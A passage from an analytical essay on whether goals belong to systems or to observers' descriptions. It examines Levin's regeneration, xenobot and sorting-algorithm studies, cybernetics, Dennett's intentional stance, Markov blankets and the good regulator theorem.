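Researchers also cannot set the target as freely as one sets a thermostat. In another species of planarian, octanol produces heads shaped like those of three other species, but chance determines which shape appears. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reproduces these shapes with a computer model of cells and physical forces. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, 2019) presents a model based on how signalling molecules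 move through the body. This model correctly predicted the results of cuts that the researchers had not yet made. Levin is a co-author of that paper, so his own group has obtained new predictions without referring to a goal.

### Adapting to barium

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated a very high search-efficiency score, about 21, for planarian flatworms that regrow barium-tolerant heads. Barium blocks the potassium channels that cells use to regulate their voltage, and planarians probably never encountered it during their evolution at the concentrations used in the experiment. Levin asks how the cells find the few genes, among tens of thousands, whose activity has to change.

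Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, repeated the experiment with a control that the original study lacked. They kept 50 worms in separate dishes of barium chloride and 35 in water. After 23 days they measured gene activity in 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium, six intact worms kept in water, and six worms that had grown from tail pieces in water. The tail-grown worms show which changes come from regrowing a head rather than from barium.

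Only 132 of about 39,700 genes differed in activity between the barium worms and the intact ones, and 42 of those also differed in the tail-grown worms. The genes that became more active included several for ion channels and pumps. Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two differed, perhaps because they had found a second solution, though two worms are too few to tell. Kapsetaki and colleagues conclude that the data do not fit the idea that each worm finds its own solution among many.

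These numbers also affect the efficiency score, which was based on the assumption that tolerance needed the right ten genes out of about 2,700. If the ten are among these 132, the score falls from 21 to about 8. The two gene counts may differ partly because the older one came from heads and the new one from whole worms.

The cells may respond to abnormal voltage or calcium by making more of certain channels and pumps until conditions return to normal, rather than searching through combinations. This would require no previous experience of barium, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without information about an open window. It would also explain why most of the worms responded alike, although a search with only one good answer would too.

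Sampling worms at intervals could help distinguish the two explanations, because a search should leave traces of failed attempts, while a regulator should approach the final pattern more directly. The 2026 experiment measured the worms only after they had recovered, and it excluded those that died. It described an adaptation but did not use the idea of a goal to alter that adaptation.

### Tadpoles with displaced faces

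As a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new places. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin reported that tadpoles with abnormal faces correct much of the error during this change. They could not do so if each organ simply moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) cites this as an example of cells reaching a target by reducing error.

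The correction has limits. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* describes defects that persist, and it notes that earlier work left unclear how the animals detect a defect. Growth alone might explain some of the improvement. An eye 0.2 millimetres out of place on a head 2 millimetres wide is off by 10% of the width. If the head grows to 20 millimetres and the displacement stays the same, the error falls to 1%. But growth could not move an eye from the wrong side of a nostril to the correct side.

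Feedback explains larger corrections well. Cells could compare the signals they receive with those appropriate to their place and keep moving until the two match, as in Friston and Levin's 2015 simulation. The goal description here amounts to the same claim as the feedback model, so the result is not evidence for one over the other.

*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes a pattern of voltages that marks out the regions of the face before they form. When researchers alter this pattern with drugs, light or added ion channels, the face changes in predictable ways. The idea of a stored target gives researchers a reason to look for such a pattern, but once they have found it, a dynamical model can include it as one more variable.

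### Xenobots and anthrobots

Xenobots are clusters of cells from frog embryos that move on their own in a dish. They matter to Levin because natural selection never favoured frogs for producing free-swimming balls of skin. Their makers disagree about what the word means. In Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues' *Biological Robots*, one of the four researchers avoids the term as non-technical, and another defines a xenobot as a set of paths through the states that frog cells can reach.

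Xenobots can do things that look purposeful. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* reports that when Blackiston and co-workers cut some xenobots about halfway through, the wounds closed within 15 minutes and none died. *Mind the matter* reports that xenobots can also assemble loose stem cells they meet into new clusters with similar form and abilities.

Anthrobots come from adult human airway cells. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* stresses that the cells had unaltered genomes and had spent decades in a flat sheet lining the donor's windpipe. Anthrobots therefore rule out one explanation of the xenobots, that only frog or embryonic cells can form moving bodies.

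Most of the movement comes from things these cells normally do in a body. Some xenobots contain heart muscle, and *Extracellular Vesicles-Based Drug Delivery Systems* attributes their movement to its contractions. Others swim with cilia, tiny beating hairs that move fluid across a tadpole's skin. Airway cells use cilia to sweep mucus out of the lungs. When the cells form a loose ball in water, the beating moves the ball. Natural selection produced the cilia, the muscle and the ability of skin to close a wound, though not the swimming.

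*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from xenobots. It argues that organisms must be subjects that explore possibilities in their minds, because a system that merely followed a fixed physical gradient would fail at a new barrier. This overlooks feedback, which lets a system cope with a new disturbance without identifying its cause.

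Researchers used a dynamical model to design xenobots. Kriegman says the team ran simulations to find a shape likely to behave in interesting, non-random ways, such as moving forwards, then built that shape from frog cells. The designers had a goal but did not have to attribute one to the cells. A more useful test would be whether xenobots can learn, which *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* describes as unknown.

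### Gene networks that learn an association

In classical conditioning, a dog that salivates at food hears a bell each time it is fed, and later salivates at the bell alone. Researchers have found a similar effect in models of gene networks, in which the product of one gene raises or lowers the activity of others. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2013) compares the food to stress such as heat, which changes the levels of many proteins, and the bell to a stimulus that at first has little effect. In 2021 Surama Biswas, Levin and colleagues reported several kinds of memory in models of biological networks.

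Such a network need not be complicated. Take a drug D that triggers a response, a neutral chemical N that does not, and a gene M that starts switched off:

- M switches on if D and N are present together, and then keeps itself on.
- The response occurs if D is present, or if N is present while M is on.

At first, N alone does nothing. After one dose of both, N alone triggers the response. The network stores the pairing only in whether M is on, so none of its connections change. An electrician could build the same circuit from relays. Unlike the dog, which stops salivating if the bell rings often enough without food, this network never unlearns the association.

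Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, report that conditioning also makes networks more integrated. They measure how much more of a network's future can be predicted from the whole network than from its parts separately. Greater integration does not imply a goal. In the small network above, the response to N comes to depend on a combination of N and M, though the network isn't trying to reach anything.

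Levin and Biswas have also proposed a medical use for conditioning. Their patent application, filed in 2022, describes giving a patient a drug together with an inert agent, on the rationale that a gene network may come to respond to the inert agent. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* looks for ways to reset what a network has retained from earlier exposures.

The psychological concept of learning did help here. The effect follows from the equations, but someone who looked only at the equations would have little reason to pair two chemicals and then test one alone. However, a system can learn an association without having a target. The evidence also comes from computer models, so experimenters still have to show that the method works in living cells.

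### Sorting numbers without a controller

Undiscovered mechanisms are hard to rule out in a living cell, so Zhang and colleagues studied three sorting algorithms, short procedures that computer science students learn for putting numbers in order. In the usual versions, one controller compares and moves the numbers. In theirs, each number in a row of 100 controls its own moves. The numbers stand in for cells that arrange organs from head to tail.

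A run starts with the numbers in random order. All of them then apply a rule at the same time, until nothing more changes:

- **Bubble:** an element swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
- **Insertion:** an element swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller and everything to its left is already in order.
- **Selection:** an element has a target place, at first the far left. It swaps with the element there if it is smaller, and otherwise its target moves one place to the right.

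All three rules sort the row. If comparisons and swaps both count as steps, the bubble version needed two-thirds as many steps as the traditional algorithm and the insertion version needed half as many, while the selection version needed slightly more than its traditional counterpart.

Zhang and colleagues then made some elements faulty. A movable faulty element never starts a swap, but others can swap with it, while an immovable one stays where it is. The researchers counted an error wherever a number was smaller than the one to its left. In every case the new versions ended with fewer errors than the traditional ones.

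For the bubble rule, one can work out why. With one movable faulty element there were no errors at all, because either member of a wrongly ordered pair can start the swap, and at least one of them works. An immovable element acts as a wall. The numbers on each side sort themselves but cannot cross. The largest number on its left is then nearly always larger than the faulty element, and the smallest on its right nearly always smaller, which makes almost two errors. Averaging over all the places and values that faulty elements might have gives these figures:

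| Immovable elements | Errors expected from walls | Errors measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 5.37 |

The decentralised version is more robust, which could be useful to engineers, but one would expect these errors from numbers that sort themselves between fixed obstacles.

### "Delayed gratification"

Levin considers a system's ability to move away from its goal in order to reach it a sign of intelligence, as when a dog goes round a fence. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in the sorting runs. They measured progress by counting the numbers that were larger than their left neighbour, and noted each time this count fell before rising further. Their index of "delayed gratification" compares the later gain with the earlier loss.

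With the bubble rule, the index rose from 0.24 with no faulty elements to 0.37 with three. It rose from 1.10 to 1.19 with insertion and showed no clear trend with selection. Zhang and colleagues infer from the two increases that the elements backtrack in response to obstacles rather than just wandering at random.

But the backtracking depends on how one measures progress. In the row 2, 4, 1, 3, only one neighbouring pair, 4 and 1, is in the wrong order. Swapping them gives 2, 1, 4, 3, which has two such pairs, so by the study's measure the swap was a step backwards. If one counts all wrongly ordered pairs, neighbours or not, the number drops from three to two, and two more swaps sort the row.

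The same holds for every swap under the bubble and insertion rules, with or without faulty elements. Each swap corrects exactly one wrongly ordered pair and creates none. A random row of 100 numbers has 2,475 such pairs on average, and the study's runs took an average of 2,449 swaps with bubble and 2,483 with insertion. Elements therefore never take a detour under these rules, the two for which the index rose, so something other than detours must explain why the index rises with the number of faulty elements.

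Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", because no element checks whether its last move helped. The row as a whole does lack feedback, since nothing monitors how well sorted it is. But each element compares itself with another, and a mismatch leads to a swap that removes it, so the row contains 100 local negative feedback loops.

### Clusters of elements with the same rule

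Zhang and colleagues also mixed elements with different rules in one row, assigning the rules at random. The rows still sorted themselves completely. The researchers tracked the share of neighbours that had the same rule. With two rules, this share starts at about 0.5 and ends there too, because the final order depends only on the numbers. During sorting, it peaked at 0.72 for bubble with selection, 0.69 for selection with insertion and 0.65 for bubble with insertion. The researchers had not expected elements with the same rule to cluster, because no element has information about its neighbours' rules.

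They suggested a simple cause themselves. Selection sorts a row in about 1,100 swaps, fewer than half as many as either of the other two rules. Elements that follow the selection rule reach their part of the row early and sit together until the slower ones arrive.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used only the numbers 1 to 10, with ten copies of each, so that clusters could survive in a fully sorted row. The clusters lasted in the mixes that included selection sort, with final shares of 0.65 and 0.70. In the mix of bubble sort and insertion sort, which are about equally fast, the share peaked early. They accept that these results fit the explanation based on speed.

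Elements following the bubble and insertion sort rules clustered only weakly when mixed. Their clustering peaked at 0.65, against 0.61 in a control where elements had different labels but followed the same rule. The gap was wider for the other pairs, at 0.07 for bubble with selection and 0.12 for selection with insertion. According to a figure caption, however, the controls stayed close to 0.5, which would make all three gaps larger.

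Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the clustering seems to aim for a particular value, such as 0.69. By Levin's definition, a system with a goal reaches it despite disturbances. One could test whether the clustering meets this definition by scattering a cluster halfway through a run and seeing whether it forms again. An average that settles at 0.69 is not enough evidence, because an average can settle even if the system doesn't recover from disturbances.

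In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim objects that once each element acts for itself, one is no longer studying the original algorithm. That is a fair objection to the clusters, which need elements with different rules, but it is weaker against delayed gratification, which the study also found in the traditional versions of the algorithms.

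The sorting model did lead to a new prediction. *Collective intelligence* says that no existing model predicts what head a flatworm would grow if half its stem cells came from another species. Zhang and colleagues predict a patchwork of tissue from the two species, based on the clusters in the sorting model. The prediction is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. But it came from running the rules and watching the result, which is the usual way to use a dynamical model.

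### Levin's 2025 proposal

Levin thinks these results call for more than new vocabulary. In the talk *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence*, he asks where the targets of growing tissue come from if neither selection nor the environment specified them. In *Ingressing Minds* (2025), he answers that bodies draw on a structured space of patterns, which he calls Platonic. He says this erases "artificial distinctions between life and machine", since patterns from the same space shape both. Closer To Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* quotes him as saying that some of the causal input to life and mind "originates outside the physical world".

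Part of this is uncontroversial. A row of 100 different numbers in random order has, on average, 2,475 pairs in the wrong order, whatever the computer is made of and whoever programmed it. Neither physics nor history made this true, but it helps explain how long the sorting takes. Many mathematicians would say that such facts exist independently of us.

It is much less clear that a mathematical fact is a cause. On his Substack, mlevin77, Levin appeals to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's criterion that A causes B if changing A would have changed B. Octanol meets this criterion because researchers can give it to some worms and not to others, but no one can change a fact of arithmetic and observe the effect. Sorting 50 numbers instead of 100 changes what is in the computer, not arithmetic. Levin grants that his view is relative to the observer and considers this an advantage.

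Explaining the sorting study's results does not require an outside input either. Levin and his co-authors wrote that there is "no magic here" and that everything that happens follows from the rules. People were surprised by the clusters because they had not worked out the consequences of the rules, so their surprise is not evidence of an outside input.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* shares Levin's doubts about physical explanation and accepts his evidence from xenobots, but it rejects his separate realm as dualism. It proposes instead a "Field of Existence" in which organisms are subjects. This idea is no easier to test than Levin's.

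To make progress, Levin proposes building new kinds of bodies and using them to map the space of patterns. The map would be valuable if people could use it to predict what an unfamiliar cluster of cells will do before anyone has made it, and predict it better than they could with a simulation of the cells. The designers of the first xenobots had only the simulation, and it was good enough for them to design a body that moved.

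## Are the goals in the system or in the observer's description?

Someone who says that a thermostat has a goal may be reporting a fact about the thermostat or choosing a convenient way to describe it. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave support to both readings in the founding paper of cybernetics. They defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that one may interpret as directed to a goal, which makes purpose depend on an observer. But they also wrote that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. A person who decides to carry a glass to the mouth selects a purpose, they argued, and the muscles then carry out the movement automatically. They admitted that their definition was too vague to mean much in practice, but kept the concept because they found it useful.

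### Taylor's objection and the greyhound track

The American philosopher Taylor (1950) objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the definitions were far too broad. The cyberneticians had called any change in a thing relative to its surroundings "behaviour", so a motionless rock behaves whenever something moves past it.

They defined a goal no more strictly, as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with something else. Ponce (1978), in *La definición de sistemas teleológicos*, reports Taylor's complaint that any such correlation could count as the goal. For example, a torpedo that hits a ship has also reached a definite distance from the nearest lighthouse. Taylor added that a thing has no final condition until it is destroyed, and that it would be absurd to call its destruction its goal. He thought purpose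 involves desire and belief, though he used "belief" broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

Rosenblueth and Wiener tightened their account in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950). They imagined a greyhound track where a mechanical dog runs alongside live ones, all chasing a mechanical hare. Over many races, an observer finds that the dogs change course when the hare does, but the hare doesn't respond to the dogs. On their account, this dependence makes the hare the goal of all the dogs, including the mechanical one. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes another case from the reply, in which a car follows a man down a road to run him over. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person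 or a mechanism steers.

They now required a purposeful object to receive signals from its goal and adjust its course flexibly. They also held that the less energy it takes to redirect an object, the more purposeful it is. By these standards, a falling stone does not have the ground as its goal, and a clock does not have the moment it stops as its goal.

This answers a good part of the objection. Anyone can check what a torpedo is following by moving things around. If someone moves the ship, the torpedo turns, but moving the lighthouse makes no difference. Still, more than one goal can fit the results. A torpedo that steers by sound will follow a ship's propeller or a decoy that makes the same noise. The experiment shows that sound controls the steering, but not that the torpedo's goal is to reach ships. Ponce credits Taylor with the general point that the same behaviour can fit very different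 purposes.

Ponce objects that if purpose comes in degrees, the reply gives no way to tell where it begins. She also notes that some processes with an apparent goal, such as childbirth, run on positive feedback, in which each step strengthens the next instead of correcting it.

In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness without the word "purpose". He called a system directed to a state if it keeps or regains that state because some of its parts change to compensate for changes in others. The parts must also be able to vary independently. A pendulum returns to its lowest point after a push, but it fails this test because its position determines the force that pulls it back. A thermostat passes because someone could wire its heater to run at any room temperature. Nagel's test therefore separates the thermostat from a marble in a bowl, which the free-energy principle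 does not.

This account is still too broad because, as Carl Hempel and Hugh Lehman pointed out, it makes the sound of the heartbeat one of the heart's goals. In 1977 Nagel went further and excluded machines, arguing that a goal-directed process needs a programme that evolution produced. This requirement excludes the thermostat because of its history rather than its behaviour.

### Serving a purpose and having one

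In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the crew that fires it. It has sensors and a motor, but Jonas thought it lacked the interest in how things turn out that connects sensing and moving in an animal. He traced that interest to the animal's need to keep acting in order to exist. A torpedo has no such need, since it still exists when switched off.

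The distinction explains why the torpedo seems to have too many goals. Sound controls its steering, but the crew wants to sink a ship, so "its goal" can refer to the sound or the ship, depending on whether one is describing the mechanism or its users.

But a machine built for a job may still have purposes of its own. People breed greyhounds to race for owners and gamblers, yet the dogs want to catch the hare. To show that the machine has no purposes, Jonas needs his further claim about interest, and a race will not reveal whether the mechanical dog has an interest if it runs exactly as the live dogs do. Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted that result because they held that people and machines do not differ as objects of scientific study. Jonas would reply that a science restricted to outward behaviour leaves out interest, which is the point in dispute.

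### The intentional stance

Levin draws on Dennett's intentional stance, which an observer can take without finding an interest inside the system. Dennett contrasted it with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer takes the physical stance by applying the laws of physics to what the thing is made of, and the design stance by assuming it will do what its designers built it to do. An observer takes the intentional stance by asking what it would be rational for the thing to do, given the beliefs and desires the observer attributes to it.

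Predicting a chess program's next move from the physical stance would mean tracking currents through billions of transistors. From the design stance, it would mean tracing the program line by line. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the program wants to win and predicts that it will capture an undefended queen. That prediction will sometimes be wrong, but it takes only a few seconds.

Dennett saw that this could include as many things as the 1943 definition had. One can say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and this fits everything the lectern does. But the description doesn't help anyone predict more than they could without it, so Dennett gives it no weight.

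Dennett thought that beliefs are part of a real pattern in behavior and don't exist only in the observer's description. He imagined Martians who can calculate a stockbroker's every movement from physics. They would correctly predict how the broker's finger moves to dial a number, but would miss that many quite different movements would have placed the same order. In Dennett's view, an observer who has no word for this pattern has overlooked something.

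Dennett allowed that one might say a thermostat believes the room is too cold. But someone could attach the same device to a fish tank or an oven, so nothing about it ties the belief to rooms. If an engineer gives it other ways to detect cold, such as a camera that notices shivering, and other ways to respond, such as ordering fuel, fewer alternative descriptions fit. The agent description therefore becomes less arbitrary as a system gains connections to its surroundings. For Dennett, then, a thermostat and a person differ in degree, and that difference does not depend on anyone's taste.

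Levin's scale of persuadability, from *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, turns the stance into an engineering measure. A house guest who knows nothing about electronics can predict what the heater will do from the thermostat's dial. An electrician with a wiring diagram can make the same predictions and can also say what will happen if a relay jams. The thermostat's goal is the most useful thing for the guest to know, but the wiring diagram is more useful to the electrician. An estimate can depend on the observer and still be tested, because both people can write down their predictions and compare them with what the heater does.

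Levin also wants to drop the quotation marks around words such as "knows" when they are applied to simple systems. He notes that Newton did not invent one term for the force on falling objects and another, "shmavity", for the force on the moon. But Newton could calculate both the fall of an apple and the path of the moon from a single law, and no comparable law yet covers what a thermostat knows and what a mouse knows. For an ordinary thermostat, "it turns on below 20 degrees" is as simple as "it wants the room at 20 degrees" and predicts the same things, so prediction gives no reason to prefer the description that mentions a want.

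### Are Markov blankets real boundaries?

Friston's principle could remove the observer if a Markov blanket marked where a system ends whether or not anyone was looking. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga, Joe Dewhurst and Manuel Baltieri argue that the term covers two ideas. Judea Pearl used what they call Pearl blankets to work out which variables in a statistical model are relevant to a given one. Friston blankets are supposed to be physical boundaries between an agent and its surroundings. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not by itself establish that Friston blankets exist.

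Suppose the outdoor temperature and a heater's output both affect a room's temperature, which affects a thermometer's reading. The outdoor temperature then has a Pearl blanket consisting of the room's temperature and the heater's output, because someone who knows both learns nothing more about the outdoor temperature from the thermometer. But nobody thinks the weather senses and acts through this blanket. If the modeller adds a variable for how far the window is open, that variable joins the blanket, even though nothing outdoors has changed.

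The philosopher of science Mel Andrews made a broader complaint in *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021). Andrews argues that the free-energy principle is a formal structure for building models and has no empirical content of its own, so critics who call it false and supporters who treat it as a discovery about nature both mistake the mathematics for the world. Gardner and Baulin, who work on the framework at the Active Inference Institute, raise a similar worry in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025). They write that describing systems as literally performing inference risks confusing the model with the system it describes. They add that Markov blankets are hard to apply to things with porous or short-lived boundaries, especially when much material flows across them.

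Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). They accept that the principle is a map, but say it maps things that themselves behave as if they were maps of their surroundings. They argue that describing these things in terms of inference therefore doesn't confuse the map with the territory. The reply is fair, but it relies on the words "as if", and a thing can behave as if it had a model without having one. Anyone who accepts this defence can't then use the principle to show that a system really has beliefs or goals.

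Work from 2025 makes the boundaries look less arbitrary. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Ramstead present an algorithm that takes data on the small-scale parts of a system and labels each part as inside an object, on its boundary or outside it. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow an object that moves through a medium or exchanges matter with it, the kind of case that troubled Gardner and Baulin. In simple simulations, it correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle (a row of hanging balls that pass on a knock), a burning fuse and a model cell.

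People still choose which quantities to record and what kind of model to fit. But given those choices, the data determine where the boundary falls, and the algorithm can get it wrong. That is a good reason to treat some Markov blankets as more than a modeller's convenience. However, the burning fuse also has a boundary, which moves along it, and no one thinks the fuse has goals, so finding a boundary doesn't show that a system has them.

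Identifying a system's boundary also doesn't settle where its preferences come from. In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, Bruineberg describes someone standing under a shower that is too hot. A good scientist would conclude from the evidence that the shower is too hot. The bather has to treat being burned as extremely improbable, and turn the tap until the water matches that expectation. So the brain would have to be a "crooked scientist", committed in advance to the theory that its owner is alive and well. Bruineberg argues that free-energy minimisation is adaptive only because of this optimistic bias, and that the bias has to match the conditions in which the animal can really live. A human body cannot survive at 10 degrees, whatever its nervous system expects and however an observer describes it.

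### Does every good regulator need a model?

If successful control always required an inner model, observers would have less freedom in how they describe a system. Roger Conant and Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, claimed that it does in the title of their 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), they proved that any regulator that is as simple as possible among those that keep the outcome as predictable as possible must be a homomorphic image of the system. Roughly, its states follow the system's states in a coarser form.

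Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than the title of their paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Suppose a room can be freezing, cool or hot, and a controller heats it in the first two cases and cools it in the third, always bringing it to 20 degrees. The controller's two responses are a coarse copy of the room's three states, so it counts as a model. If the controller instead chooses at random between two equally good heaters, it regulates just as well, but its response no longer depends only on the state of the room. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex, so their theorem doesn't cover all good regulators. A "model" in their sense also doesn't have to predict anything, since it can be a three-row table that matches each state to a response.

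*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a result that does cover every good regulator, at least among deterministic systems that change in separate time steps. Biehl and his co-author Baltieri had earlier criticised parts of Friston's programme, and the paper grew partly out of an effort to see what his argument amounts to without its technical assumptions.

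They start with an agent, an environment and a "good set", the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the two stay in the good set forever. To show this, an observer has to name a regulating set, a group of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. The observer then attributes to each agent state the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the regulating set.

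A simple thermostat makes this concrete. Let the room warm by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cool by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches on when the reading falls to 19, switches off when it rises to 21, and otherwise stays as it is. If it starts on at 19, the pair repeats a cycle of four combinations:

| Thermostat | Room | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
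| On | 19 | Room warms to 20, thermostat stays on |
| On | 20 | Room warms to 21, thermostat switches off |
| Off | 21 | Room cools to 20, thermostat stays off |
| Off | 20 | Room cools to 19, thermostat switches on |

An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 and turns on the heater should expect 20 or 21. If the thermometer then reads 21, the thermostat switches to "off", which includes 21. Its state doesn't record the exact reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow a belief to become vaguer than the evidence warrants, as long as it doesn't exclude a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

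They prove that an agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way as having beliefs according to which its goals are always met. This holds whether the agent regulates a room or its own body temperature, and in both cases the beliefs are about its environment.

But the beliefs depend on the observer's choices. Suppose someone else also counts 18 degrees as acceptable, and adds the case in which the room starts at 18 with the heater on. "On" now stands for the belief that the room is at 18, 19 or 20. The same thermostat, behaving the same way, now has a different belief. Virgo and colleagues say that an observer has to choose which system to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it. They don't think these are inherent properties of a system. Following Dennett, though, they do say that the patterns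 that make an interpretation possible are real.

The model can also be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open by existing. It has only one state, so its one belief, that things are as they should be and will remain so, never changes. The theorem covers the doorstop, but Virgo and colleagues see no need to take its beliefs seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs change with every clue. They suggest the important difference is how closely an agent's internal states are intertwined with its surroundings, but they have not yet developed a measure of this. They also don't share Conant and Ashby's conclusion that an engineer must build a model before building a regulator.

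The possibility of a trivial model is the part of the result that matters most for agency. If even a doorstop can be said to have a model, having a model in this sense cannot distinguish agents from anything else that does its job.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues, nearly all at Google DeepMind, extend the observer's role from beliefs to agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They take four conditions from earlier work in philosophy and biology: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior in light of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

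A system's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person uses to explore may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes one includes in the analysis. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

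Goals are the hardest thing to attribute to a system, because even simple objects can be described as having them. A broken thermostat that always sends out the setting for 20 degrees seems to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill or of appearing to be a rock. Researchers who try to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour face the same problem. Any behaviour is consistent with the machine valuing every outcome equally, since every action is then as good as any other. The behaviour alone can't rule this out, so researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

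Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical, and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, since a passenger at rest relative to a moving train is moving relative to the platform. But physicists have exact rules for translating between frames, and in every frame they agree on whether two trains collide. No such rule yet exists for translating between frames in which a thermostat is an agent and frames in which it isn't. Frame-dependence could therefore mean that agency, like speed, is a real quantity that must be measured relative to something, or that "agent" is a loose word that people apply by different standards, and the four examples fit either reading.

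Some differences also persist whatever frame one chooses. If someone turns the dial to 18 degrees, a working thermostat lets the room cool, while the broken one keeps sending the setting for 20. This is the same kind of test as the greyhound experiment. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behaviour leaves goals undetermined "without intervention". Intervening shows which of the two thermostats has a target that controls what it does, though not whether to call the working one an agent.

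### Possible, predictive, or the system's own

Much of the disagreement since 1943 comes from confusing three claims about a system. The first is that someone can describe it as an agent. The second is that this description predicts its behavior better than rival descriptions do. The third and strongest is that the description refers to purposes of the system's own, which Jonas thought an animal has and a torpedo does not.

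Mathematics alone can show that a system can be described as an agent. A theorem by Virgo and colleagues shows this for anything that regulates successfully, and the free-energy equations show it for the Watt governor and the engine it controls. No experiment is needed, so the result, which holds for a doorstop as well as a detective, carries little information.

Experiments can test whether the agent description predicts better than an alternative. For a fair test, researchers using each description should start with the same information and predict the effect of an intervention they haven't seen. The flatworm experiments came closest to showing such an advantage, while in the sorting experiments a simpler description beat the agent description. Researchers can run the same test on language models. Any advantage they find is provisional, since someone may later find a simpler description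 that predicts just as well.

A goal isn't shown to be the system's own just because assuming it helps predict the system's behavior. The easiest way to predict a chess program is to assume that it wants to win, but nothing happens to the program if it loses. A better prediction that doesn't mention goals also doesn't show that the system has none. A hungry dog would still want food even if a perfect simulation of its molecules predicted its movements better than "it wants food" does.

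To judge whether a goal is in the system, we can look at what the target does for the system, where the target came from and what happens to the system when it misses. The thermostat and the body differ here, however an observer describes them. Someone can set a thermostat to 10 degrees for a year without harming it, while a person whose body temperature falls to 10 degrees will normally die. Virgo and colleagues mention that their mathematics could include this difference if the good set consisted of all the states in which the system still exists. The observer could then no longer choose what counts as success. But the doorstop would also succeed by this measure, because it goes on existing without doing anything.

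## Does an agent have to produce and maintain itself?

Unlike a doorstop, a living cell falls apart if it stops working. Some philosophers and biologists consider this a difference in kind, and conclude that only things that produce themselves can have goals of their own. They have a good case for the first claim, but the conclusion about goals needs a further step that is much less well supported.

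### The stone objection

A pebble on a beach may last for thousands of years. If the free-energy principle covers everything that lasts, the pebble "minimises free energy" just as a fish does. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, fit a pebble into Friston's scheme by counting the molecules on its surface as sensory states, the molecules next to them as active states and the rest as internal states. The sea affects the active molecules only through the surface, so the pebble has a Markov blanket.

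When Friston extended the principle to living things in 2013, he granted that keeping disorder low is not enough to distinguish an organism from a petrified stone. He and his colleagues later looked for the difference in planning. Critics who start from biology look instead at what a thing has to do to stay in existence. A pebble doesn't have to do anything, and as waves slowly grind it down, no process inside it replaces what it loses.

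### A cell that rebuilds itself

Most of a cell's proteins break down within hours or days, and its membrane needs constant repair. Metabolism, the chemistry inside the cell, can make the replacements only because the membrane keeps the ingredients together. Such a system is precarious, meaning its parts decay unless its own activity rebuilds them.

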